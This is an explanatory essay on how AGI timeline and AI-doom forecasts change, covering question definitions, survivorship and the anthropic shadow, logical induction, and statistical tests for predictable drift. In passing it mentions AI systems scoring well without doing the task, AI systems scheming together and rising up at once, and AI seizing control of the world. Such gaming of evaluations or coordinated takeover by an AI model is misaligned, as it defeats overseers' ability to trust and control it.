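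- Do they define the event in the same way? Grace, Korzekwa and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers, who gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047. The same survey's median for the full automation of labour was 2116, as Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, point out. They add that the wording of a question can shift the answer by 10 to 15 years even when the definition is the same.
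- Do they depend on the same conditions? The researchers' 2047 date assumed that science would continue undisrupted.
- Did the same people answer? If the median of a group moves after new members join, it is possible that nobody changed their mind.

The forecast date for AGI depends heavily on how AGI is defined. Metaculus has two AGI questions, each with a community prediction that aggregates its users' forecasts. In 2026, the median was September 2027 for the first "weakly general" AI system and November 2030 for the first "general" one. *Are Metaculus AI Timelines Inconsistent?* lists the criteria. A weakly general system must pass a fairly easy version of the Turing test, do well on a language-understanding test and a school mathematics exam, and learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. A general system must pass a two-hour Turing test with hostile judges, answer expert questions in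 many fields, solve programming problems and assemble a model car.

The car requirement explains part of the gap between the dates. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* calls the general-AI definition both too strict, because it requires robotics, and too lax, because it does not require long projects or original scientific ideas. A system could meet every criterion and still be unable to do most remote jobs. If a newspaper reports "AGI by 2027" one month and "AGI by 2030" the next, it may be quoting two different forecasts, neither of which has changed.

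A third Metaculus question is about how many months will separate weak AGI from superintelligence. According to the post, its endpoint has the same criteria as the general-AI question. The third question's median is 28 months, while the medians of the other two questions are 38 months apart. These figures can be consistent because, as a commenter on the post observes, the median of a difference does not have to equal the difference between two medians. The respondents also differ, since 357 people had answered the third question and about 1,900 had answered the one on general AI.

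Forecasts can depend on who makes them, even when the definition of general AI is the same. According to 80,000 Hours, 33 superforecasters, people with outstanding records on political questions, gave a 25% chance in 2022 that general AI would arrive by 2048. In 2023, Samotsvety, a forecasting group that had studied AI more closely, gave about a 28% chance that it would arrive by 2030. Some of that gap may be due to the release of ChatGPT between the two forecasts rather than to who made them.

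Forecasters sometimes overlook the conditions on their own forecasts. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) published new forecasts for the AI Futures Project in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. In an appendix, they admit that the group had been unclear about whether its earlier forecasts allowed for deliberate slowdowns, such as government intervention. The supporting documents implied that they did, but some of the forecasters had assumed the opposite. The group decided that from then on it would forecast what happens if development goes as fast as is technically feasible, which it considered more informative than guessing how likely various slowdowns are.

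Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 60% chance by 2030 at full speed and a 10% chance with a slowdown, and thinks a slowdown is 25% likely. Their overall probability is 0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.1, or 47.5%. If they published that number in one edition and the full-speed number in the next, readers would see a rise of 12.5 points even though the forecaster's views had not changed.

A conditional forecast can also drift predictably while its condition stays the same. Suppose a forecaster will learn next month whether AI progress is fast or slow, and considers the two equally likely. If progress is fast, they will give AGI by 2035 a 90% chance given full-speed development, but they will give full-speed development only a 40% chance because governments will be alarmed. If progress is slow, they will give AGI by 2035 a 40% chance given full-speed development, and full-speed development a 90% chance.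 Today their forecast for AGI given full-speed development is (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.4)/(0.4 + 0.9), or 55%, because full speed is more likely in the slow case, which gives that case more weight. Next month the forecast will be 90% or 40%, for an average of 65%. They should therefore expect it to rise by about ten points, even though all their probabilities are coherent.

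## Why might survivors see p(doom) fall?

If AI causes human extinction, nobody will be left to revise their p(doom) to 100%. People can only publish revisions while they survive, and surviving longer lowers the probability of extinction before a fixed date. Published forecasts for that date can therefore fall steadily even if every forecaster is coherent.

Suppose that in 2026 a forecaster gives AI a 20% chance of causing extinction by 2050, at a constant hazard rate of about 0.9% a year. The chance of surviving to 2036 is then 91%. A survivor in 2036 has 14 years of risk left instead of 24, and so should put the chance of extinction by 2050 at about 12%. In the other 9% of futures, extinction has already happened and no forecaster is left to raise the estimate to 100%. The average across all futures, weighted by their probabilities, is still the original 20%: 0.911 × 12.2% + 0.089 × 100%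 = 20%.

Real survivors would also learn other things by 2036, and some would end up above 12% and others below it. The average is still fixed. If p is the probability of extinction by the deadline, q is the part of it that falls before the later forecast, and A is the average credence across all surviving futures, then

p = q × 1 + (1 − q) × A, and so A = (p − q)/(1 − q).

This is the earlier rule for a quiet period, except that it now holds on average whatever else the survivors learn.

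Forecasts fall as a deadline approaches without the event, even when no forecasts are missing from the record. Suppose the 20% were for a major AI accident that people would survive. A forecaster who reached 2036 without one should still fall to 12%. But in the 9% of futures with an accident, someone would be alive to record 100%, so the average across all futures would be 20%. With extinction, no one is left to record the 100%, so the surviving records average 12%.

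### Mistaking survival for bias

A historian in 2036 might collect the forecasts of everyone who said 20% in 2026 and find that they now say 12% on average, a drop of 8 points. If the historian expected the revisions to average zero, they would conclude that the forecasters had started too high, even though the forecasters had updated coherently.

To correct for this, the historian can compare each new forecast with (p − q)/(1 − q) instead of with p. If that value is about 12%, a survivor who says 12% has not drifted. One who still says 20% has become more worried by about 8 points, and one who says 8% has become less worried by about 4.

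Correcting for survival requires the forecaster's original probabilities for both 2036 and 2050. Someone who gave extinction a 20% chance by 2050 but only 2% by 2036 should, if they survive to 2036, put the chance by 2050 at about 18%. A historian who had only the original 2050 figure and assumed a constant hazard would expect 12%, and would wrongly conclude that the forecaster had become more worried. Surveying more forecasters does not solve the problem, because they all survived the same decade.

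The problem is also smaller for p(doom) as people usually define it, which includes permanent disasters that leave survivors. If AI systems took control of the world and kept humans alive, or if a catastrophe killed most people but not all, someone could still record it. Suppose half of the 20% in the example covers such outcomes, and the witnesses can still publish. The average recorded forecast in 2036 would then be 16% instead of 12%.

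### Is survival evidence of safety?

These figures assume a known hazard rate. The forecaster in the previous section was instead unsure of the rate, and thought a yearly chance of 10% and one of 1% equally likely. If the event is extinction, ten years of survival lower the forecaster's probability of extinction by year 20 from 53% to 25%. If the forecaster could learn nothing about the rate from surviving, that probability would fall only to 37%.

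The philosopher John Leslie gave the best-known argument that people can learn something from having survived. In *Universes* (1989), he imagines a prisoner facing a firing squad of fifty marksmen, all of whom miss. Leslie argues that the prisoner should look for an explanation, such as that the marksmen meant to miss, even though only a surviving prisoner could wonder why they missed.

*Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argues that survival can make a dangerous world look safe. The effect is named for the catastrophes that people could never find in their own past, because they would have prevented those people from existing. For example, nobody will discover that a 100-kilometre asteroid hit Earth within the last million years, however often such asteroids strike planets.

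Their simplest model has one possible catastrophe, such as the eruption of a supervolcano. It happens with probability P, and humanity survives it with probability Q. Among worlds with survivors, the proportion that had the eruption is

PQ/(1 − P + PQ).

With P at 50% and Q at 10%, this is 1/11, or about 9%. Survivors who estimated the risk from their own history would on average put it 5.5 times too low. As Q approaches zero, the factor grows without limit, and Ćirković and colleagues conclude that we should have "no confidence" in estimates based on history for events that would certainly have killed everyone. They therefore reject the argument that particle colliders are safe because the Earth and Moon have survived billions of years of more energetic collisions with cosmic rays. They write mainly about natural risks. They list AI among the human-made risks, and they think we can usually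 learn little about those from the distant past.

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts the calculation but argues that it leaves out the evidence provided by survival itself. Worlds with survivors tend to have had fewer eruptions than their true rate would suggest. But worlds with a high rate are much less likely to have survivors, and the two effects cancel.

Suppose survivors look back over eleven periods and find one eruption. Exactly one eruption is about 72 times more likely if the chance per period is 1 in 11 than if it is 1 in 2. Under either rate, humanity had the same 10% chance of surviving that eruption. Once the survivors know how many eruptions there were, their survival therefore gives them no reason to raise their estimate above 1 in 11. Crisford makes the same point in *Against Anthropic Shadow* (2022) by imagining catastrophes that kill nobody but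 sometimes turn the sky green. People who see a blue sky should still estimate the rate of catastrophes by counting them.

The natural reply is that a person must exist to make an estimate, whereas the sky need not be blue. Someone who fishes with a wide-meshed net learns nothing about small fish from catching none. Similarly, a researcher who seeks out ten centenarians on a Mediterranean diet learns nothing about the diet from finding that none of them died young.

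Thomas answers that the centenarians are uninformative because the researcher would have found some whether or not the diet was healthy. If the researcher had chosen ten young people at random and all ten had lived to 100, that would have been strong evidence. Thomas imagines Jill, who lives safely on Mars and studies Earth's history, to show that the observer's existence makes no difference. She can clearly count Earth's survival as evidence that eruptions are rare. Jack, who lives on Earth, knows everything relevant that Jill knows. His only additional knowledge is that he is Jack, which is no more likely at one eruption rate than at another.

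Jonas Moss defended the anthropic shadow on statistical grounds in the comments on Crisford's essay, arguing that people should always condition on their existence because they can never observe anything else. Crisford replied with a thought experiment about two guns, one that fires 999 times in 1,000 and one that fires once in 1,000. A player picks one at random, fires it at their own head and survives. If survival were no evidence about which gun they held, they would have no reason to keep it for a second round. But players who keep the same gun have about a 50% chance of surviving both rounds, while players who switch have about one chance in 1,000. Moss later withdrew the defence.

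The same test works for forecasts. In *Anthropically Blind* (2023), King considers a coin that is equally likely to be fair or to always land on zero. The player dies if it lands on one. After seven zeros, ordinary updating gives a 1-in-258 chance of death on the next flip, while someone who thought survival uninformative would still say 1 in 4. King rewards accurate forecasts with cookies that go to a friend, so the reward counts even if the player dies. A player who chooses a forecasting rule before the first flip does best with ordinary updating.

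King's approach suits AI forecasts because today's forecasters exist before the danger they are forecasting, so they resemble the young people chosen at random more than the centenarians. The forecaster at 53% can check the rival rules against conservation of expected evidence. They expect a 37% chance of extinction in the first ten years. If they planned to say 37% after surviving those years, their average later credence would be 0.63 × 37% + 0.37 × 100%, or 61%, well above the 53% they hold now. Only the ordinary update to 25% keeps the average at 53%.

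The shadow can return under special assumptions about how to reason from one's own existence. One approach is to treat yourself as a random member of some group of observers, called a reference class. Crisford finds that the shadow remains if there are very many inhabited planets and the class contains only observers at the same point in their planet's history. Such observers would exist somewhere even if catastrophes were common, so our survival would not be evidence that catastrophes are rare. But it is hard to say which alien civilisations are at "the same point", and a wider class removes the effect.

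In *SSA rejects anthropic shadow, too* (2023), Taylor tests the two main theories of anthropic reasoning. The self-sampling assumption treats you as a random observer from the world that actually exists, while the self-indication assumption also favours worlds with more observers. Taylor supposes that the Cold War was equally likely to have had a 99% or a 10% chance of ending in extinction. Before accounting for survival, the probability of the higher risk is 50% under self-sampling and about 44% under self-indication, which gives dangerous worlds less weight because they tend to hold fewer people. After accounting for survival, it is 1.1% under both. The theories can still give different results when the worlds that remain possible differ in population. Self-sampling then favours worlds with fewer people in total, and so a shorter future for humanity. This is the doomsday argument, which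 depends on how many people will ever live, not on any gap in the historical record.

The critics have the stronger argument, at least for forecasts made before the danger begins. But survival is evidence only about dangers that people have faced. People would learn little about what superintelligent machines would do from ten safe years without them.

### Forecasters who do not know the time

The rule that present credence should equal expected later credence has other problems besides survival. The philosopher Frank Arntzenius describes five puzzles in *Some Problems for Conditionalization and Reflection* (2003). Several depend on self-locating uncertainty, or uncertainty about who you are, where you are, or what time it is.

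In one of them, a prisoner's fate depends on a fair coin. A guard will switch off the cell light at midnight if the coin landed one way and leave it on if it landed the other. The prisoner has no clock. At 11.30 pm the light is on, as it would be in either case, but suppose the prisoner, judging by their sense of time alone, thinks there is a 40% chance that it is already past midnight. Seeing the light on should then raise their credence that it will stay on from 50% to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6), or about 63%.

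At 6 pm, the prisoner already knew that the light would be on at 11.30 and that they would have lost track of time, so they could foresee a rise of 13 points with no possible fall to balance it. Yet they do not seem to make a mistake at either time. Arntzenius concludes that both reflection and updating by conditioning can fail for a rational person.

*Person moments make sense of anthropics* argues instead that none of these puzzles requires people to change their beliefs except by conditioning on evidence. As the title suggests, the remedy is to treat each person at each moment as a separate possibility. If the light goes off at midnight, the prisoner's evidence that it is on now rules out every moment after midnight. If the light stays on, those later moments remain possible. The evidence therefore favours the light staying on.

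This explains why the prisoner's credence changes, but the simple form of reflection still fails here. The prisoner knows roughly what time it is at 6 pm but not at 11.30, so their later credence rests on less information in one respect, and they have no reason to adopt it in advance. This exception hardly matters for published AI forecasts, because forecasters know the date.

### How large is the effect?

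Survival lowers the average forecast by p − A, which equals q(1 − p)/(1 − q). When q is small, the fall is roughly q times the chance of avoiding extinction until the deadline. The table gives the results for extinction by 2050, assuming a constant hazard from 2026.

| Forecast in 2026 | Hazard per year | Survivors' average in 2029 | Survivors' average in 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.2% | 4.4% | 2.9% |
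| 20% | 0.9% | 17.7% | 12.2% |
| 50% | 2.9% | 45.5% | 33.3% |
| 90% | 9.6% | 86.7% | 73.9% |

Under these assumptions, no starting forecast would fall by more than five points in the first three years. If a forecaster expects the danger to come later, their forecast should fall even less. For example, if someone's forecast is 20% and only half a percentage point of that risk comes before 2029, surviving until then should lower the forecast by about 0.4 points. The main exception is forecasts with short deadlines. Someone who gives extinction a 50% chance by 2036, at a constant hazard, should lower that forecast to 38% if they are still alive in 2029.

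Survival cannot explain a rise in p(doom), because (p − q)/(1 − q) is never greater than p. Individual survivors may still become more worried, like the passengers who see no sign on the riverbank, but something other than survival must have raised their estimate. Assuming a constant hazard, survival alone would have lowered Carlsmith's estimate by about a tenth of a percentage point over the thirteen months in which it doubled, even if all of the original 5% had been for extinction.

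## Can a credence move through thought alone?

Carlsmith's estimate may have risen without much new evidence. He recalls that fairly soon after releasing his 5% estimate, he thought about what it implied and saw that it was too low. People often change their minds this way, but the standard theorem doesn't allow for such changes, because it describes a reasoner who has already worked everything out.

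### Why a perfect reasoner never reconsiders

The laws of probability require that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) illustrates how demanding this is with a digit of π. Suppose the 87,653rd digit is a 7. Then this is a mathematical truth, so every statement implies it, including 1 + 1 = 2. A coherent reasoner must therefore be as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2, without doing any calculation. Someone who has not calculated the digit and gives a 7 a 10% chance is breaking the laws of probability, even though 10% is the sensible answer.

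This person has logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about what follows from things one already knows. Thought can reduce it without any new observation. Hacking's 1967 essay *Slightly more realistic personal probability* quotes the statistician Leonard Savage's complaint that a person who had to bet on a remote digit of π would have to compute it to comply with the theory, even if the computing cost more than the prize. Hacking proposed enforcing the law about A and B only once the person knows that A implies B. Garrabrant and colleagues object that this does not settle what probability to give before then.

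The statistician I. J. Good had recognised the problem by 1950, and later wrote about probabilities that change through thinking, without new empirical evidence. For example, a chess player might study a position for ten minutes and go from 50% to 90% sure that White can force a win, even though no pieces have moved and the position and the rules already determined the answer.

Thinking of this kind can change P(H|E) before E arrives. It can also change a forecaster's credence in H without any new observation. The proof of conservation of expected evidence does not cover this second kind of change, because it averages only over what the forecaster might observe.

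A related puzzle in the philosophy of science is the problem of old evidence. On the standard account, which Eells sets out in *Bayesian Problems of Old Evidence*, evidence E supports a theory T if P(T|E) is greater than P(T). But if a scientist is already certain of E, then P(E) is 1 and P(T|E) equals P(T), so E cannot support any theory. Yet astronomers had long known that Mercury's orbit shifts in a way Newton's theory could not explain, and when Einstein's general relativity explained it, physicists rightly took this as strong evidence for the new theory.

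Garber's *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory* connects this puzzle with logical uncertainty. The physicists already knew about Mercury, but they had just learned that general relativity implies the shift. Similarly, an AI forecaster may have known for years that AI systems sometimes score well without doing the task, and only now notice that an argument for AI risk predicts this. Their p(doom) can reasonably rise, even though they have no new empirical evidence.

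### Does the rule survive without evidence?

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey held that people can rationally change their minds without responding to any definite observation. *Radical Probabilism* (Demski, 2020) applies this view to logical uncertainty. The usual betting argument for conditioning works only if the bookmaker knows how the forecaster will update. People often cannot say how they would react to an argument until they have thought it through, so the betting argument does not require them to condition. Conservation of expected evidence still applies to them, because a separate betting argument supports it without referring to evidence.

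Suppose a forecaster gives AGI by 2035 a 10% chance, but expects that after a month's thought they will give it 15% on average. By their own lights, they should accept three trades:

- today, sell for $10 a ticket worth $100 if AGI arrives by 2035;
- today, pay $15 for a ticket that will pay $1 for each percentage point of next month's credence;
- next month, buy back the first ticket at $1 for each percentage point of the new credence.

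If next month's credence is 20%, the second ticket pays $20 and buying back the first costs $20. The two amounts cancel whatever the credence turns out to be, so the forecaster is certain to lose $5. They should therefore expect no net change in their credence from a month of thinking, just as with a month of news.

Like the reflection principle, the argument assumes that the forecaster trusts their later judgment. Demski admits that people have no clear rule for telling which changes count as better thinking and which as disruption.

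### Logical induction

The bets show that predictable drift through thought is a fault, but they don't show that a reasoner with limited computing power could avoid it. Garrabrant and colleagues, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, proved that a computer program can eventually avoid such drift. Their method, logical induction, treats credences as prices in a market.

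1. Each day, the program sets prices for shares in mathematical statements. A share pays $1 if its statement is true, so a price of 10 cents represents a credence of 10%.
2. A separate process slowly proves theorems and adds them to a list.
3. Traders buy and sell shares at the program's prices. A trader is a strategy that turns the prices so far into orders for the day. It must be efficiently computable, meaning that the time needed to work out its orders for day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n.
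4. A trader exploits the market if its possible winnings grow without limit while its possible losses stay limited. To value its shares on a given day, one considers every way of labelling statements true or false that is logically consistent with the theorems proved so far.
5. The prices satisfy the logical induction criterion if no efficiently computable trader exploits them.

Suppose the program always charged 50 cents for a share in "1 + 1 = 2". A trader could buy one share a day, risking 50 cents on each until a proof appeared. After that, every share would be worth $1, and the trader would gain 50 cents a day forever. The criterion rules out such prices.

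The program satisfies the criterion by simulating the traders. Each day it combines a growing number of them, each with a limited budget, into one large trader. It then searches for prices at which this large trader can gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars on day n, whatever turns out to be true, so its total gain never exceeds a dollar. No single trader can profit without limit, because the large trader would then do so too.

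### What the theorems guarantee

Let S₁, S₂, S₃ and so on be statements that an efficient program can write out, such as "the nth digit of π is a 7". Let Pₙ be the prices on day n, and let m be a later day given by some easily computed rule, such as m = 2n. The price on day m is itself the result of a computation, so on day n the market also has prices for statements about it. These give an expected value, written Eₙ. The "no expected net update" theorem is

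Pₙ(Sₙ) − Eₙ[Pₘ(Sₙ)] → 0 as n → ∞.

For any margin, however small, there is a day after which the current price of each day's statement is within that margin of its expected later price.

The self-trust theorem is closer to van Fraassen's reflection principle. Roughly, given that the later price of Sₙ will be above p, the current credence in Sₙ is at least p, minus a shortfall that shrinks to zero as n grows. The theorem guarantees little when the probability of a later price above p also shrinks to zero.

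The theorem also uses a slightly blurred threshold instead of a sharp one, because exact reflection fails for some statements. One example is the statement "on day m, the price of this statement will be below 50 cents". If the price on day m is exactly 50 cents, the statement is false, so credence in it given that price should be zero, not the 50% that van Fraassen's formula requires.

Both theorems describe what happens in the limit and guarantee nothing about any particular day. Garrabrant and colleagues give no bound on how long the prices take to become this accurate, and they prove that no computable formula can bound how long the price of a provable statement takes to approach $1. They also show that prices which satisfy the criterion still satisfy it after any changes on finitely many days, so a program could drift predictably for its first million days and still be a logical inductor.

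A person is not a logical inductor, and may revise their p(doom) only a few dozen times in their life. The theorems cannot show that any of those revisions was a mistake, or that someone who expects no net change from further thought is right. Garrabrant and colleagues did not intend the program for practical use, and it cannot choose what to think about. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter presentation of the theory, calls it a "partial solution". The main lesson for forecasters is that a reasoner can come ever closer to obeying the rule while still working out the consequences of their beliefs.

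### Looking for flaws and listening to advocates

The rule can help people plan their thinking. In *Mistakes with Conservation of Expected Evidence*, Demski (2019) points out that the possibility of observing something has to be balanced against the possibility of not observing it, which is different from observing the opposite. Suppose a forecaster with a p(doom) of 20% spends a month looking for a decisive flaw in the argument for AI risk. They give themselves a 30% chance of finding one, which would lower their estimate to 2%. If they find nothing, they should rise to about 28%, since 0.3 × 0.02 + 0.7 × 0.277 = 0.20. Finding nothing does not prove the argument sound, but if the forecaster plans to stay at 20% when they find nothing, their expected later credence is only 14.6%.

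One-sided arguments need similar care. Demski used to disregard arguments from anyone who had set out to defend a conclusion, but came to see this as absurd, because it would mean rejecting a valid proof if the mathematician had never looked for a disproof. Demski now recommends estimating how convincing a one-sided case is likely to be, then updating only on how much the actual case differs from that estimate. Someone who knows that books about AI doom always alarm them should become more worried only if the next one is more convincing than they expected, and less worried if it is less convincing, even though it argues only for doom.

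### Could Carlsmith have seen it coming?

Carlsmith estimated a 5% chance of catastrophe overall and a 65% chance that the relevant AI systems would be built. Dividing the first by the second gives about an 8% chance of catastrophe if they were built, so he was implicitly about 92% confident of avoiding it. He then imagined facing machines that surpass humans in science, strategy and persuasion, and realised that he would be far more frightened than this confidence implied. He rejected the 92% and more than doubled his overall estimate.

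Carlsmith could have found the conflict when he first published the estimate, but it did not determine which number he should change. Suppose he expected to give catastrophe a 16% chance once he faced such machines. If he kept his 65% probability that they would be built, he had to raise his overall estimate to about 10%, and if he kept the overall estimate at 5%, he had to lower the probability that they would be built to about 31%. He could also have kept both numbers and dismissed the fear as an overreaction. He compares this option to having a phobia of flying. Someone with the phobia may know that they will think a crash much more likely once they are on the plane, but they should not adopt that estimate in advance. Carlsmith decided to trust his future reaction to AI, mainly because he would know more by then.

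He could therefore have foreseen the direction, but only by doing the division, imagining the machines and deciding whether to trust his fear. That thinking changed his estimate, and if he had finished it before publishing, he would have published the higher number. A forecaster can predict the result of thinking they have not yet done if, for example, their earlier second thoughts have mostly gone the same way, but a single revision is not enough to show such a pattern.

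The size of the change is less puzzling than its direction. Carlsmith's 5% was the product of six probabilities, so small changes to several of them compound. Raising the middle four by about a fifth each (80% to 95%, 40% to 48%, 65% to 77%, and 40% to 48%) doubles the result. Similar reductions would have halved it.

New evidence may also have played a part. Carlsmith says the evidence since 2021 may have been worrying enough to justify such a large increase, but that he may also simply have been wrong, in which case it is best to say "oops". He remembers noticing the problem soon after releasing the report, which suggests that much of the change came from thought.

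### Changes from day to day

Carlsmith's worry also varies from day to day. Some days he cannot see how things could go well, while on others the idea that AI systems will scheme together and then all rise up at once seems too specific for him to believe.

Large swings in credence can be coherent. In one of his examples, someone expects their p(doom) to average 10% after they see a powerful new model, with a 5% chance that it jumps to 99% and a 5% chance that it falls almost to zero. Their estimates in the remaining 90% of cases must then average about 5.6%. But such swings should come from learning something, and a change of mood rarely provides information about AI.

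Grace suggested to Carlsmith that this happens because people can hold only part of their evidence in mind at once, and different parts come to mind at different times. Suppose a forecaster starts at 10% and knows of four considerations, two that each double the odds of catastrophe and two that each halve them. Together, the four leave the estimate at 10%. If the forecaster recalls a random two each day, they will say 10% on two-thirds of days, 31% on one-sixth and 3% on the remaining sixth.

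These daily numbers are not a martingale. They average about 12%, so after a day at 31% the forecaster should expect the next day's number to be about 19 points lower. The forecaster would do better to write down all four considerations and weigh them together. A forecaster who gives a journalist 3% in March and 31% in June may not have learned anything or reached a new conclusion in between.

A logical inductor's prices cannot swing like this forever. If a price kept falling below 10 cents and then rising above 30, a trader could make at least 20 cents each time by buying low and selling high. Radical probabilism similarly requires beliefs to settle down eventually, though no single change of mind is irrational. Neither requirement has a deadline, so a few years of changing moods would not violate either.

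### Numbers with nothing behind them

Sometimes a person has no underlying estimate to recall, like the person in Carlsmith's example who gave two wildly different chances of a potato president. Carlsmith imagines the questioner accusing them of being a bad Bayesian, which he thinks misunderstands what happened. The person never had a probability distribution over what they would say after each possible next thought, and gave a number only because the questioner insisted. Their answer is like a logical inductor's price on the first day, before the market has had time to correct it.

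Carlsmith thinks the rough probability of AI doom is worth debating, unlike the potato's chances. One practical test is whether a forecaster can say what would change their estimate, and by roughly how much. An estimate built from six explicit steps passes this test more easily than one given on the spot in an interview.

Nobody should defend a poor estimate merely to stay consistent. Carlsmith imagines a sceptic with a p(doom) of 0.00002% who sees alarming demonstrations of AI and now finds 20% reasonable. The old estimate implied at most a one-in-a-million chance of ever reaching 20%, so the sceptic may feel obliged to settle on a lower number. But if the old estimate was little more than a guess, the one-in-a-million limit is no more reliable than the guess and gives the sceptic no reason to stop short of 20%.

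## How can predictable drift be detected in a record of forecasts?

Someone reviewing a forecaster's record can check whether the revisions were predictable without knowing what each revision should have been, which would usually require seeing all the evidence the forecaster saw. If the forecaster's credences form a martingale, nothing known on the day of one forecast can predict the average of the next revision. Statistical tests therefore check whether something known that day, such as the forecaster's previous revision, predicted the next one.

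The simplest test is to average all the revisions and check whether the average is further from zero than chance would explain. This works only when "yes" means the same kind of outcome on every question, as with questions about whether AI will reach various milestones by 2030. In a mixed set of questions the average means little, because rewording "Will the treaty survive?" as "Will the treaty collapse?" reverses the sign of every revision to that question. The three tests below avoid this problem.

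### Do revisions follow earlier revisions?

Nordhaus (1987), in *Forecasting Efficiency*, tested whether revisions to a forecast are correlated with earlier revisions to the same forecast. Write Rₙ for the revision Pₙ − Pₙ₋₁. The test fits the line

Rₙ₊₁ = a + bRₙ + error

to a large number of revisions. For a coherent forecaster b should be zero, because they already know Rₙ before they make the next revision. A positive b means that revisions tend to continue in the same direction, which is the mark of sluggish updating. A negative b means that they tend to reverse.

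Suppose new evidence warrants a fall from 40% to 20%, but the forecaster moves only half the remaining distance each month. The forecast goes to 30%, then 25%, then 22.5%. Each revision is half the previous one, so b is 0.5, and anyone who noticed the first fall could have predicted the others.

Nordhaus followed successive forecasts of one event because this can give a more powerful test than following forecasts of a series of different events. He found a positive correlation between successive revisions in 50 of 51 tests on forecasts of the economy, energy consumption and oil prices. Nordhaus and Durlauf (1984) had already examined about 1,200 revisions from 1978 to 1982 and found that forecasters absorbed news slowly, as if they disliked making large, sudden changes. Efficient forecasts should usually look jagged, though a smooth record can look like careful judgment.

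The test can give different results for individual forecasts and for their average. Lahiri and Zhao (2020), in *The Nordhaus Test with Many Zeros*, studied 72 professional forecasters of US growth, inflation and unemployment. They found that b was between −0.02 and −0.11 for individuals, a slight tendency to overreact, but between 0.40 and 0.61 for the average forecast. Because forecasters may take in news differently, their average can update too slowly even when they do not. A slow average is therefore poor evidence that any particular forecaster updates too slowly.

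Random error pushes b the other way. If a forecaster's true credence stays at 30% but they carelessly report 32% one day, the record shows a rise of two points followed by a fall of two, which looks like overreaction.

Noise of this kind seems to matter on Metaculus. *Is Metaculus Slow to Update?* checked about 1,000 yes-or-no questions to see whether one day's change in the community prediction predicted the next day's. Overall, the changes tended to reverse. The reversal was stronger on questions with few forecasts, as one would expect if noise caused it. The busiest questions showed slight momentum, with a correlation of about 0.1, estimated by eye. Over two days, forecasts on these questions tended slightly to reverse instead.

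The author admits having to "torture the data" to find any momentum, is not fully convinced that it exists, and has little confidence that the result applies to any specific question. Even if it does, a correlation of 0.1 accounts for only 1% of the variation in the next day's changes. The study also provides little evidence about drift over years. A forecast that climbs ten points a year climbs about 0.03 points a day, which daily noise would easily hide.

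Sluggishness is easier to measure when an observer can calculate what the evidence warranted. Angelini and De Angelis (2026), in *When Do Markets Fully Process Public Information?*, did this for 1,438 professional basketball games on Kalshi, an exchange where people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens. They built a model that estimates each team's chance of winning from pre-game prices and the state of play. When the model's probability moved by one point, the market price moved by only about 0.64 points in the same minute, and that shortfall predicted further price movement over the next several minutes. Trading costs prevented any easy profit from this. Nobody has a comparable model of AI risk, built from thousands of finished cases.

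### Are the forecasts calibrated at every stage?

Forecasts are calibrated if events given a 20% chance happen 20% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. They should be calibrated whether they are made a year, a month or a day before the deadline. Suppose that a year ahead, forecasters give a 30% chance to each of many events, and only 20% of these happen. Once the questions resolve, each forecast has moved to 0% or 100%, and the average is 20%, so the forecasts fell by an average of ten percentage points over the year. If they were calibrated by the last month, the fall came before then.

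Prediction markets often fail this test at some stages and pass it at others. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (Le, 2026) analysed 353 million trades on the exchanges Kalshi and Polymarket. Prices in political markets stayed too close to 50%. On Kalshi, a political contract priced at 70 cents a week before resolution corresponded to a probability of about 83%, so a trader should have expected the price to rise by about 13 cents on average. Weather prices were too extreme in the last two days. *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays* (Moshrefi, 2026) found that sports prices on Kalshi were well calibrated in the middle of a contract's life but not near its end. A single calibration score for a whole record can hide errors that occur only in some markets or at some stages.

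A forecaster can also be calibrated at every stage and still revise predictably. Suppose a claim starts at 50%, and each day brings an independent signal that is right 75% of the time. A forecaster who ignores earlier signals reports 75% or 25% based on the latest one. Each report is calibrated, because claims given 75% turn out true 75% of the time. But after a day at 75%, the next signal has a 62.5% chance of being favourable, so the expected next report is about 56%, an average fall of 19 points that an observer could predict.

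### Does the movement match the fall in uncertainty?

The forgetful forecaster keeps changing their mind without becoming any more certain. Augenblick and Rabin (2021) turned this observation into a test in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*. They measure movement as the sum of the squared revisions. They measure uncertainty as p(1 − p), where p is the forecaster's credence, so uncertainty is 0.25 at a credence of 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. For a coherent forecaster, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty.

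The proof takes one line of algebra. If the credence goes from P to P′, the movement minus the fall in uncertainty is

(P′ − P)² − [P(1 − P) − P′(1 − P′)] = (2P − 1)(P − P′).

At the time of the first forecast, P is known and the expected value of P′ is P, so the right-hand side has an expected value of zero. Adding up the steps gives the result for a whole path. If the question eventually resolves, uncertainty ends at zero, so the total expected movement is P₀(1 − P₀), where P₀ is the starting credence.

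Augenblick and Rabin illustrate this with someone who watches two coin tosses and estimates the probability that both land heads. The estimate starts at 25%. If the first toss is tails, it falls to 0%, so the movement is 0.25² = 1/16. If the first toss is heads, it rises to 50% and then goes to 0% or 100%, so the movement is 1/16 + 1/4 = 5/16. The two cases are equally likely, so the average movement is 3/16, which equals 0.25 × 0.75.

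Suppose a forecaster's p(doom) goes from 10% to 50%, back to 10%, up to 50% and back to 10%. Each of the four changes adds 0.4² = 0.16 to the sum of squared changes, for a total of 0.64. A forecaster who starts at 10% should expect a total of at most 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, even if they follow the question until it resolves. This forecaster's total is about seven times that, and they are no more certain than when they started.

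Another forecaster goes from 50% to 100% in ten equal steps. Each step contributes 0.05² = 0.0025, for a total of 0.025, while uncertainty falls by 0.25. The forecaster has become certain with a tenth of the expected movement. If many of their forecasts looked like this, they would probably be responding to each piece of news too slowly, a little at a time.

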